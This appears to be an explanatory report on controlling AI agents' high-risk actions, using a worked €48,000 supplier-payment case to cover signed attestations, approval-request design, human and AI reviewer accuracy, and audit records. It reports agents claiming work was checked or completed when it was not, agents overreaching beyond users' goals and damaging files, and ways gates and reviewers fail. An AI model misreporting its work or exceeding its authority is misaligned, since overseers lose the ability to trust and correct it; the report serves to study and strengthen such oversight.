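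Sometimes the company must revoke a permission before it expires. The survey's triggers for revocation include a cancelled task, a leaked credential, a changed model or prompt, and an abnormal pattern of calls. It recommends four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that an administrator can withdraw an agent's authority without deleting its identity record. Revocation is harder once the agent has delegated, because other agents may have their own tokens, and harder still if some of those agents belong to another company. Reid and colleagues say that controls across organisations depend on closing several gaps, including one in agent identity standards.

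Most of these proposals for passing authority along a chain are at an early stage. Surapani and colleagues describe the agreement among them as a design intuition shared by a few sources, not a consensus.

### Evidence from independent sources

Even if the officer's authority is certain, the goods may not have arrived. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes allowing certain high-risk actions only with attestations, which are signed statements by identified parties that a particular fact is true. The agent can plan its work freely but cannot carry out these actions itself. It can collect and deliver the attestations, but it cannot create them because it does not have the signing keys.

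The model is a proof of concept without a field trial. Salfeld-Nebgen has published working software but gives no measurements of its speed, cost or error rate. The paper shows that the parts work together, but not how well they would work in a company.

For the €48,000 payment, the process would go as follows:

1. The agent declares its intent to pay the invoice to a central service, the hub. The hub issues a random identifier for this request and returns a list of the attestations it needs.
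2. The agent contacts each source on the list. The source checks one condition and signs a statement that contains its own name, the identifier, an expiry time and the facts it has established.
3. The agent submits the statements, and the hub checks them.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the facts in the statements. The same facts always lead to the same decision, and the default is refusal.
5. If the policy permits the payment, the hub makes it or gives the agent a signed permit for this payment only. The hub also adds the decision to a tamper-evident log.

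The third step consists of four checks.

| Check | What the hub verifies | A payment it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The statement matches the public key that the source registered beforehand | Someone changed a digit of the account number after the source signed |
| Binding | The statement contains the identifier of this request | The agent submitted last month's approval |
| Freshness | The statement has not expired | The confirmation of the bank details is too old |
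| Completeness | Every statement on the list is there | The finance officer has not answered |

The policy receives only facts from statements that pass these checks. If the invoice includes the line "already approved by the manager," or the agent reports that everything looks fine, the decision does not change. This is an advantage over a gate that relies on a call's arguments, because the agent writes those arguments.

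When a condition depends on a calculation, such as an early-payment discount, the model lets the agent run approved code and submit proof that the code ran correctly.

### A policy for the €48,000 payment

The company could require three attestations:

- The accounting system signs that the invoice matches the purchase order and the delivery, and that €48,000 is still owed.
- An employee in the treasury phones the supplier and signs that the supplier has confirmed the new account. The employee takes the phone number from the original contract, because whoever changed the bank details the day before may have changed the number too.
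- The named finance officer signs an approval of the payment.

Let I be the full amount of the invoice. The policy is then

permit ⇐ M ∧ B ∧ (I ≤ €10,000 ∨ F)

where ∨ means "or" and

- M holds if the accounting system's statement has the same supplier and invoice number as the payment, and the amount still owed is at least the amount of the payment;
- B holds if the treasury's statement has the same supplier and account as the payment;
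- F holds if the finance officer's statement has the same invoice number, amount and account as the payment.

In every other case, the hub refuses.

The rule can use the invoice amount, I, alone, although the earlier rule for split payments also needed T, the total already paid, and a, the amount of the proposed transfer. M requires that a be no more than the unpaid balance, I − T, so total payments cannot exceed I. If a €9,800 invoice had already been paid in full, a second payment would fail because nothing would be owed.

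The repeated condition that details be "the same" matters because, without it, facts about one software version or account could be used to allow an action on another. Salfeld-Nebgen's sample policy for releasing software requires passed tests, at least 80% test coverage, two approvals, no unresolved comments and no serious vulnerabilities, but it does not compare the version that passed the tests with the version the agent is about to release. The identifier ties each statement to a request, but it is a random string that contains no version or account number. Unless the hub fixes such details when it issues the identifier, or the policy compares them, the treasury could confirm one account and the agent could pay into another.

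Binding each approval to a single request also slows some legitimate business. A supplier who agreed to five monthly instalments, for example, would need five approvals from the officer. The company could avoid this by treating the whole instalment plan as one action.

### Doctors, notaries and agents

Salfeld-Nebgen takes the model from older institutions. In the paper's main example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug in the United States needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), each from a different source. A notarised document identifies the date, the parties and the transaction, so nobody can use it for another transaction. Nobody monitors how the doctor or the parties reached their decision.

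Much of this carries over to agents because it does not depend on who or what is acting. Evidence from someone other than the actor and rules that everyone knows in advance are as useful for an agent's payment as for a doctor's prescription. For the same reason, finance departments have long separated ordering, receiving and paying.

But the paper's claim that institutions govern the act and not the actor is only half true of doctors. Doctors can prescribe only after years of training and examinations, a licensing board can end their careers, and patients can sue them. Checks on the prescription address the risks that remain. An agent faces the same checks without these other safeguards. The paper's sample policy for prescribing requires a valid DEA licence, which an agent does not have, and does not specify whose licence counts. The payment policy avoids this problem by requiring a named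 officer, but somebody still has to establish that the agent is fit to prepare payments.

A mistaken rule can also do harm faster when an agent follows it. A doctor sees a limited number of patients in a day, so a mistake in the prescribing rules causes harm slowly, and a pharmacist may notice it. An agent could submit hundreds of properly documented payments under a mistaken policy in an afternoon. A daily limit on the number and total value of payments would restore some of the delay that comes with human work.

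If a company suspends one copy of a faulty agent, the other copies continue with the same fault, so the suspension has to reach every copy with the same code and model. The Coalition for Secure AI's proposal would help because it ties an agent's identity to its code and model. Two copies of one model may well make the same mistake, so the hub should not accept a statement from one as independent evidence about the other's work.

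### When a signed statement is false

Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the hub cannot determine whether a signed statement is true, and the whole model rests on the assumption that the sources are honest and independent. Similarly, notaries in the United States generally certify who signed a document, not whether its contents are correct.

The simplest failure is an honest mistake, such as a warehouse worker recording a delivery against the wrong order. A stolen signing key is more serious. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo warns that a compromised key makes attacks much harder to detect because statements signed with it look legitimate.

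Three signatures also give less protection than they appear to, because the accounting system, the treasury and the officer each attest to something different. If the treasury employee misheard the account number, the other two statements could be correct and the €48,000 would still go to the wrong account. The officer might notice, but probably only by repeating the treasury's work. The company needs a second source for the bank details, and an obvious candidate is the comparison of name and account number that euro-area banks must offer.

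That source must also be independent in practice. If two systems with separate keys both read the same supplier record, one wrong entry makes both their statements false. The supplier could sign its own bank details instead, but then the company depends on how well the supplier protects its key. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation loses unilateral control once its agents work in an environment shared with others. The two companies would therefore need to agree beforehand on who may sign and how each learns that the other's key is no longer valid.

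### Between check and use

A statement that was true when the source signed it can become false before the payment is made. Suppose the accounting system signs at 09:00 that €48,000 is owed, the treasury reaches the supplier at 11:00, and the officer approves the payment at 15:00. If the accounting statement expires after four hours, it is invalid from 13:00, and the hub refuses the payment even though everybody has approved it. If it expires after 24 hours, the payment goes through, but the company pays twice if an employee already paid the invoice by hand at noon.

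Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that expiry times limit this risk but don't remove it. For facts that can change suddenly, the paper recommends a short expiry or a new check immediately before the action. In the purchasing case, the accounting system can answer in seconds, so it should sign again after the officer has approved. A phone call takes up an employee's time, and suppliers rarely change banks twice in a week, so the treasury's statement could reasonably last for two days.

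The policy already covers one kind of change. If someone edits the supplier's record again at noon, the money still goes to the account the supplier confirmed at 11:00, because the rule checks the payment against the treasury's statement, not the record.

Even with fresh evidence, an invoice can be paid twice. Two agents working on the same invoice could each declare a request and receive separate identifiers. If both query the accounting system within the same second, both get a correct statement that €48,000 is owed, and each payment passes all four checks. To prevent this, the accounting system has to reserve the amount when it signs the first statement, so that the second shows nothing left to pay.

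The same gap affects authority. The officer may learn something at 15:05 and want to withdraw the approval, or the company may suspend the agent while the hub is still waiting for a statement. Surapani and colleagues note that a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. A signature on an approval remains mathematically valid after the officer changes her mind, so the hub also needs to check for revoked permissions at the last moment.

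### Legitimate payments for the wrong purpose

All three attestations can be true even when nobody wanted the payment, so evidence about the facts cannot replace evidence about authority. For example, an employee might ask the agent only to check the invoice, but the agent also requests payment. The goods have arrived, the account is correct, and the officer assumes that the employee wants the supplier paid. Salfeld-Nebgen's model does not compare the agent's declared intent with the user's actual goal. An authorization envelope would catch this case, because permission to check an invoice does not include permission to propose a payment.

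Other cases get past both. An employee may buy €48,000 of equipment that the company does not need from a genuine supplier, with a matching order and a real delivery. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this kind of failure to a doctor who follows every procedure to prescribe a drug for an illegitimate purpose. A harmful plan may also consist of steps that are each legitimate. The paper recommends adding human review of new or unusual patterns. The finance officer partly provides this here, as long as the officer considers the purchase as well as the paperwork.

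The model also enforces whatever policy the company has written. If a typing error set the rule's limit at €100,000, the hub would still apply it and produce strong evidence for every payment.

### Cost and the choice of actions

Each attestation takes time, and someone has to build and maintain the connection to each source. Salfeld-Nebgen considers this proportionate for high-stakes actions and possibly disproportionate for routine ones. The time required also depends heavily on how the policy is worded. Suppose the company pays 1,000 invoices a month, 20 of them to suppliers with new bank details, and a phone call to confirm an account takes 15 minutes. Requiring B for every payment, as the rule above does, would take 250 hours of calls a month, while requiring it only for new bank details would take five.

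The cheaper rule is

permit ⇐ M ∧ (¬C ∨ B) ∧ (I ≤ €10,000 ∨ F)

where C means that the supplier's bank details have changed since the last undisputed payment. But C is now a fact on which the decision depends, so the hub needs an attestation for it too. A record system that overlooked a change would remove the phone call exactly when it was needed.

Under the model, the company decides which actions to govern. Surapani and colleagues suggest three risk levels. An agent can carry its own narrow permission for low-risk reading. The system that holds the resource should check medium-risk operations, and high-risk actions should need fresh approval from the person or policy that holds the authority. They class payments as high-risk, along with deletions and software releases. This is too coarse for a purchasing department, because a payment's risk depends on its amount and the age of the bank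 details.

A list of governed actions can also omit a step that a later action depends on. In the purchasing case, someone changed the supplier's bank details a day before the payment, apparently without having to prove anything. In Salfeld-Nebgen's model, the hub issues a signed receipt for every governed action, and the policy for a later action can require that receipt. In the paper's example, an agent may prescribe for a transferred patient only if there is a receipt for the release of the patient's earlier records. The company could likewise make every change of bank details a governed action and refuse to pay into a new account without the receipt. The treasury would then phone the supplier when the details change, while a mistake still costs nothing to correct, rather than when a €48,000 invoice is waiting.

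## What the human reviewer sees and decides

The finance officer's signed approval proves that she allowed the €48,000 payment. It doesn't prove that she read the request, or that she would have refused a bad one. Her approval is meaningful only if four conditions hold:

- She understands the action, including where the money will go and whether the company could get it back.
- She has the authority to refuse, even if a manager or the supplier is waiting.
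- She has time to consider the request before the payment goes out.
- She refuses when refusal is warranted.

The company can design the request and the reviewer's job so that she has the understanding, authority and time to decide. But a list of her approvals cannot show whether she refuses when she should. A reviewer who carefully approved 500 good requests leaves the same list as one who approved them all without reading them. Article 14 of the AI Act, where it applies, requires a design that lets people understand, monitor and override a system, but it cannot guarantee that they will refuse when they should.

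### From a yes/no prompt to an approval request

Many agents ask for approval with a prompt that shows only the name of a tool and two buttons. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this the minimal interface and gives ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus as examples. Some developer tools also let the person edit the action before approving it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, a prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains. The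 reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they cannot show how often prompts prevent it.

An approval request is everything a reviewer sees when asked to allow or refuse a proposed action. For the €48,000 payment, a poor request and a better one might look like this:

| Field | Poor request | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action and arguments | "pay_invoice, supplier 20417, 48000.00" | Pay €48,000.00 in one transfer for this invoice, to the account that has been in the supplier's record since yesterday |
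| Expected effect | Not shown | The money leaves the company's account on approval, and the company owes nothing more on the invoice |
| Reversibility | Not shown | None after the transfer; any refund depends on the recipient and the banks |
| Who asked | "Purchasing agent" | An employee in purchasing, by name, who told the agent to "deal with" the invoice and did not mention payment |
| Evidence and its source | "All checks passed" | Accounting system, 14:50: the invoice matches the order and the delivery. Treasury, 11:00: the supplier confirmed the new account by phone, on the number in the original contract |
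| What is unknown | Not shown | Who changed the bank details, and why. The bank has not yet compared the name with the account number |
| Alternatives | Allow or deny | Schedule the payment for tomorrow; ask the employee what she meant; refuse this transfer; refuse any payment on this invoice |
| Deadline | Not shown | 11:00 in two days, when the treasury's confirmation expires. The invoice is due in nine days |
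| Default if nobody answers | Not shown | No payment; the employee receives a notice |

The poor request is accurate, and an officer who trusts the agent could approve it within seconds. The better request gives her reasons to hesitate, because the employee may have wanted the invoice checked, not paid, and nobody knows who changed the bank details. The deadline also shows that she does not have to answer today.

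Several of these fields follow from research on coding agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend that permission systems show more clearly whether an action can be reversed, separate what an agent may do from what the user intended, and let people refuse one action without ruling out the whole approach. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible forms of an action, such as drafts or staged execution. For example, an agent could schedule a payment for tomorrow so that the officer can still cancel it tonight.

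If the officer edits the amount, the result is a new tool call. The gate should check the new call too, because the earlier attestations cover only the original payment.

The gate and the attestation hub, not the agent, should fill in the fields, because the agent's account of a payment may be persuasive but wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution. Claude Code's AI reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

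### Why "all checks passed" is not evidence

Agents often hand back work they have not checked. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often this happened in 45 sessions that Khan held with a coding agent between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each lasting from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes. A program searched each of these for an independent check after the last edit, such as a test, a run of the changed script or a look at the page in a browser, and found none in 224 (25.1%).

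Khan then inspected random samples by hand, without relying on the program's labels. Of 30 episodes that the program had labelled unverified, 25 really were. Of 30 that it had labelled verified, 29 were. The two researchers corrected the estimate for both kinds of error:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

The first product counts the episodes that the program correctly labelled unverified, and the second adds the unverified ones it missed. Their sum gives an estimated 23.4% of code-editing episodes that ended unverified (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

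The figure comes from one product and one developer, who also did the inspection. It depends on what counts as a check. The program's first version recognised fewer kinds of check and gave 42.1%. The program could not detect tests that Khan ran outside the agent, so some of these episodes may have had a human check. But it also counted checks that failed.

The agent's own to-do lists were even less reliable. Of 322 items it marked as completed after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark. Nobody has measured this for purchasing agents, but the result is reason enough to name the source of every piece of evidence in an approval request, so that the officer reads "matches the order, according to the accounting system" instead of just "checked".

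### What people approve

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not show that users are careless. To find out whether people refuse when they should, researchers have to know which requests deserved refusal.

In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic reported the experiment in its announcement making the AI reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so real users might be more careful.

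Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which repeated requests wear down a person's attention. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because even early in a session testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands. Sending people fewer requests would probably reduce these approvals, but not nearly enough.

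An experiment with everyday tasks points the same way. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for one day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's goals and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three arrangements:

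| Who decides | Requests per person | Total time | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| An AI reviewer, which passes doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| The person's own standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

The AI reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the people in its group, who saw only ten requests in total. They still approved 46% of the actions they should have refused. People who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 overreaching actions, so they had to decide on most of them when the agent was about to act. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them. The three groups rated their control similarly, so a reviewer's sense of control is a poor guide to the protection she provides.

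Yan's definition of overreach is strict. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome even though they hadn't asked for it. Of the 34 people who decided everything themselves, 30 approved the call. Recruitment was also not fully random, because Yan later added participants only to the group with standing rules.

Of 107 software practitioners who answered questions from Salerno and colleagues about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

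In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who knew of none (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. A course that warns finance staff about such incidents may therefore achieve little.

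Developers who inspected diffs, which show a file before and after a change, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives the reviewer something concrete to check. A payment request could do the same by showing the old and new bank accounts together. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and the association with diffs may only mean that careful developers are more likely to inspect them.

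### Approving the plan or the step

A reviewer can approve an agent's plan before it begins, or individual steps as they come up. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts. People engage more with plans, although they may reject one because they prefer another approach, not because they have noticed a danger.

Plans also leave out the details that matter for a payment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument. A plan to "match the invoice to the order and pay the supplier" would look fine to the officer whether it led to a correct payment or to a transfer into a stranger's account.

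The trials are few and don't settle the matter. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) let users edit an agent's plan for tasks such as currency transactions and then follow its execution step by step. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) treats confirmation as a scheduling problem in which the designer decides where in a task to place a check. Salerno and colleagues report that its 48 participants preferred checks at intermediate points to a single confirmation at the end, but this preference does not show that intermediate checks catch more errors.

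In the purchasing case, different people can give the two kinds of approval. The employee should approve the plan because she knows whether she wanted the invoice paid or only checked, and the officer should see the transfer itself.

### Whether a better display helps

A clearer request can make reviewers faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 people who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first study, the existing display listed every step the agent had taken. The list was long and tiresome to read, and participants missed small but important errors. One participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two of them.

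The researchers then tried three summaries. A flowchart of the agent's process did worst, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions did best. They built a new display from these results and compared it with the old one. They reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

- Time to find an error fell (g = −0.65).
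- Accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18).
- When people missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85).

With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still a warning for designers of approval requests, because a neat table with nine complete fields may reassure the officer more than it should. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The request should therefore present facts about the payment before explaining how the agent arrived at it, and should display the unknowns as prominently as the evidence.

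### Eight hours of false alarms

Even a well-designed request takes time to read. Assume that a large company's agents make 20,000 tool calls a day and that its gate wrongly escalates 1.2% of them, the false-positive rate in the Aegis test. Assume also that a reviewer needs two minutes for each request. Then

20,000 × 0.012 = 240 requests a day

240 × 2 minutes = 480 minutes = 8 hours

One employee would spend her whole working day on requests that should never have reached her, leaving no time for those that need her judgement. Given the margin of error on the 1.2%, there could be between 80 and 520 of these requests, which would take roughly 3 to 17 hours to review.

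In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action took about eight seconds per decision. At that speed, the 240 requests would take 32 minutes. An officer with other work to do has a strong incentive to cut the time spent on each request from two minutes towards eight seconds, and the record would look the same at either speed.

### Ways to spend attention

The most obvious way to reduce the officer's workload is to stop asking about actions that the company can undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by reversibility and by the damage they could do, and asks a person only when no rule covers the action. Suppose 216 of the 240 false alarms concern easily reversed actions, such as edits to a draft order. If the gate lets these through, 24 requests remain, and the officer can give each of them two minutes in under an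 hour. The risk is that someone sorts an action into the wrong tier, for example by treating all payments alike.

The company can also sample the actions that the gate lets through. If it checks a random tenth of the 216 afterwards, someone reviews about 22 a day. If 5% of the 216 are faulty, the reviewer has about a 68% chance (1 − 0.95²²) of seeing at least one faulty action in a day, and more than a 99% chance within a working week. Sampling is therefore good at finding a recurring fault, but it would probably miss a single wrong transfer, and it could not stop one because the review happens after the action.

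Batching keeps every request but moves them all to a fixed time. If the officer reviews all payments at three o'clock, she loses less time to interruptions and may notice that two requests concern the same invoice. The other invoices need not wait for her. Nannini and colleagues recommend that a system suspend only the steps that depend on a held action and continue with the rest. But the officer may be tempted to approve the whole batch at once, so the software should not offer a button for that.

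In the prototype from *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), each agent has a limited budget, and an action held for approval reserves part of it. This discourages an agent from sending a person too many requests. It could also discourage an agent from asking when it should, so the design suits systems in which the gate decides what needs approval.

Finally, an AI reviewer can take over most decisions. Anthropic tested Claude Code's reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At 20,000 calls a day, that is 80 false alarms instead of 240. The reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

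In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. This is a serious weakness for payments. Telling an agent to "deal with" an invoice sounds like consent, but the €10,000 rule exists because an employee's consent is not enough. A fixed rule that requires the officer's signature avoids this error because it does not depend on judging whether the employee consented.

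Adding a person to an AI reviewer may also help less than expected. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the AI reviewer alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053. The testers refused only 6 of the commands it had allowed, so together they would have stopped 943. Showing people only the doubtful cases might improve their decisions, but it did not in Yan's experiment.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

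A company can also begin with strict review and relax it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first-time acne prescriptions, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Human review loosens in three stages:

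1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions after the system has made them.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

An earlier Utah pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers prescription renewals. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% of renewals after that. Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) calls the state's approach to the pilot a flawed regulatory playbook.

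The number of patients in each stage limits what it can show. If a physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 cases without errors, that upper bound falls to 0.6%. These results help assess common mistakes but provide little evidence about rare, serious ones. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would not appear in the first 100 cases about 90% of the time.

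These bounds also assume that the physician notices every error. Suppose the physician notices only 13.6% of them, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. A system that is wrong for one patient in ten would then have a 25% chance of having no recorded errors after 100 patients. Physicians reviewing prescriptions are probably far more attentive than paid testers clicking through prompts. But staged loosening still depends on the quality of the early reviews, because a careless reviewer makes the system look ready for the next stage.

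A finance department could adopt the same design. The officer might approve the agent's first 100 payments below €10,000 before they are made, review the next 400 afterwards, and then check only a sample. Payments into recently changed accounts should always need approval first, because a later review would not bring back €48,000, whereas a patient can usually stop using an unsuitable acne cream once a review finds the mistake.

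The company would also need a rule for reducing an agent's autonomy. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, argue that an agent should gain autonomy through demonstrated reliability, though they do not test their stages empirically. Khan and Kumar K S add that it should lose autonomy automatically when its results get worse, for example after a change of model. Without such a rule, 500 good payments made by the old model would count towards the new model's autonomy.

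### Ceremony or control

The evidence partly supports the view that human approval is mostly ceremonial. Such approval can do harm, because the company may drop other safeguards, believing that a person is watching. Nannini and colleagues also relay a legal scholar's concern that the overseer becomes a "liability sponge" for failures they could not realistically prevent, although who should bear the blame is a separate question.

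Yet people do not approve blindly. In Yan's experiment, participants who decided on every action allowed 94% of the necessary actions but only 40% of those that overreached. Someone who clicked without reading would have allowed both at the same rate.

None of these experiments tested approval under all the conditions that make it meaningful. Anthropic's testers faced a stream of routine prompts in somebody else's project. Yan's participants had a plain description of each action but no evidence from independent sources. A finance officer who sees a few large payments a day, knows the suppliers and answers for the budget is in a better position. She would plausibly catch much more, but no study has measured this.

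Until one does, the company should not rely on the officer for work that software does better. The attestation policy can compare two account numbers thousands of times without becoming less accurate. The officer can ask whether the company needs what it is buying, why the supplier changed banks this week, and whether the employee meant the invoice to be paid. Software has no good way to answer these questions from the records.

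The company can also test whether she refuses when she should. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how well reviewers detect errors and intervene, instead of merely recording that an approval step exists. The company could tell her that it runs such tests, then occasionally send her a request she should refuse, with the payment disabled. One test a month gives only a rough estimate. If she refused 10 of 12 in a year, her true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%.

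## The record each action must leave

Suppose the finance officer approved the €48,000 payment, and three weeks later the supplier complains that no money has arrived. An auditor has to find out which account the money went to, whether the officer approved that account, and which rule applied. An action record exists to help people who were not there answer such questions. Even a very long log can fail to do this, because developers who want to speed up the agent may keep thousands of lines about response times without recording the officer's name.

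### Five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues also work backwards from the finding. In their account, an audit should end in a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where

- s is the action itself, here the transfer with its amount, payee and account (action recoverability);
- c is the context, meaning the steps around the action, such as a refused first attempt or an approval (lifecycle coverage);
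- ν (nu) is the result of checking the action against a stated rule (policy checkability);
- r is whoever was responsible, from the component that carried out the action back to the person who started the task (responsibility attribution);
- σ (sigma) is the protection of the record against later changes (evidence integrity).

The terms in brackets are the properties a system needs for an auditor to fill in each part. A system can have one property without the others, or have a property only partly. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of actions that appear in the record separately from the share of necessary details it keeps. If the purchasing agent's log contains all four of its tool calls but only two of the eight necessary fields for each, it covers 100% of the actions with a fidelity of 25%.

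Context is easy to lose because current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handovers as distinct phases. For example, the agent might propose five transfers of €9,600 and, after the gate holds the first, propose a single transfer of €48,000, which the officer approves. A log of completed payments would show only the single transfer, as if the agent had proposed it from the start. A log without an approval is also ambiguous, because the officer may not have given one or the software may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the beginning and end of each phase but leave the problem open.

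Responsibility is complicated here because two people authorized the payment. One chain runs from the payment tool through the agent to the employee, and the other runs to the finance officer. The paper allows for such cases by replacing the chain with a network. But the Aegis gate, the paper's own example of good recording, records the session and the component that made the call, but only part of the chain behind them.

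Under the paper's definition, a system is auditable if it reaches a threshold on each of several measures. The deployer sets the thresholds, and Nian and colleagues give no guidance on how high they should be, so a company could set them low and call almost any agent auditable. The five parts are more useful as a list of what to look for in a log.

### One missing field

A rule that software can check has three possible results when an auditor applies it to a record: comply, violate, or undecidable, written ⊥. Let π be the rule, F the set of fields needed to decide it, and L the record. Nian and colleagues prove that

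π(L) = ⊥ if some field in F is missing from every entry that could bear on π.

The proof is short. Deciding the rule requires every field in F, so if any field is missing from all the relevant entries, the auditor cannot decide the rule. The paper calls this "not a deep result", but its consequences are burdensome.

To decide whether a payment complied with the €10,000 rule, an auditor needs the amount, the identity of the approver, the payment the approval referred to, and the time of the approval. If the log records "approved: yes" but not who approved, the auditor cannot tell whether the named finance officer approved any given payment above €10,000. Keeping every prompt and tool result as well would not change this.

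The fields an auditor needs can vary from case to case under the same rule, which the proposition does not allow for. For a €40 bill, the amount alone shows that the payment complied, even if the record omits the approver. Without the approver, the auditor cannot tell whether the larger payments complied, and those are the payments the company wrote the rule for.

The paper measures this property by the share of rules that are decidable, which can hide the problem. If the company has 20 payment rules and only one requires the approver's name, the log still scores 95% without that name.

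Whether a case is undecidable also depends on what counts as the record. The officer's mailbox may still contain her reply to the approval request, and an auditor who adds it to the evidence may be able to decide the case. Searching for such evidence is practical for one disputed payment but hardly for 300. Going through the rules before deployment and listing the fields each one needs takes much less work.

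### A minimum bundle for the €48,000 payment

*Beyond Task Success* proposes such a list for any action that changes something outside the agent. Its "minimum action-evidence bundle" has seven elements. For the payment, they could look like this:

| Element | Content for the €48,000 payment | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated identity and scope of authority | The purchasing agent's own identifier; the employee it acted for; permission to propose one payment of up to €48,000 to this supplier | Who acted, for whom and within what limits |
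| Policy identifier and decision | The payment policy in the version in force that day; the €10,000 rule; verdict "escalate", then "allow" | Which rule applied |
| State before the action | The supplier's record with the day-old bank details; the unpaid balance of €48,000; the treasury's confirmation from 11:00 | What the gate and the officer could have known |
| Proposed action with its final arguments | Payment tool, €48,000.00, supplier, account and invoice number | What the agent was about to do |
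| Outcome of the review | Held; the officer's signed approval at 15:00; no exception used | Whether anyone intervened |
| Handle for the external effect | The bank's transaction number | What happened outside the company's software |
| Link to the rest of the run | An identifier shared with the three earlier calls; the gate's signed permit | How the payment came about |

The paper also describes an "evidence-poor" failure, in which an agent pauses for approval and records an approval token, but nothing connects the token to a person, the state of the records or the rest of the run. The purchase may be acceptable, but nobody can show who allowed it, so nobody can tell whether that payment followed the €10,000 rule.

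The bundle would settle much of the supplier's complaint. With the transaction number, the auditor can ask the bank where the money went. With the final arguments, she can compare that account with the one the officer approved. If they match, she would next examine the treasury's phone call.

The paper's examples of how to record the state before an action include a hash of a budget snapshot. A hash can reveal a change, but nobody can recover the budget from it. If the accounting system overwrites the supplier's old bank details, the company needs a saved copy of them as well as the hash.

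The bundle also doesn't record what the officer saw. It would contain the same approval whether her screen showed nine complete fields or only the name of a tool. A company that wants to assess the quality of its reviews should add the approval request and the time she opened it.

### Two permitted actions and one breach

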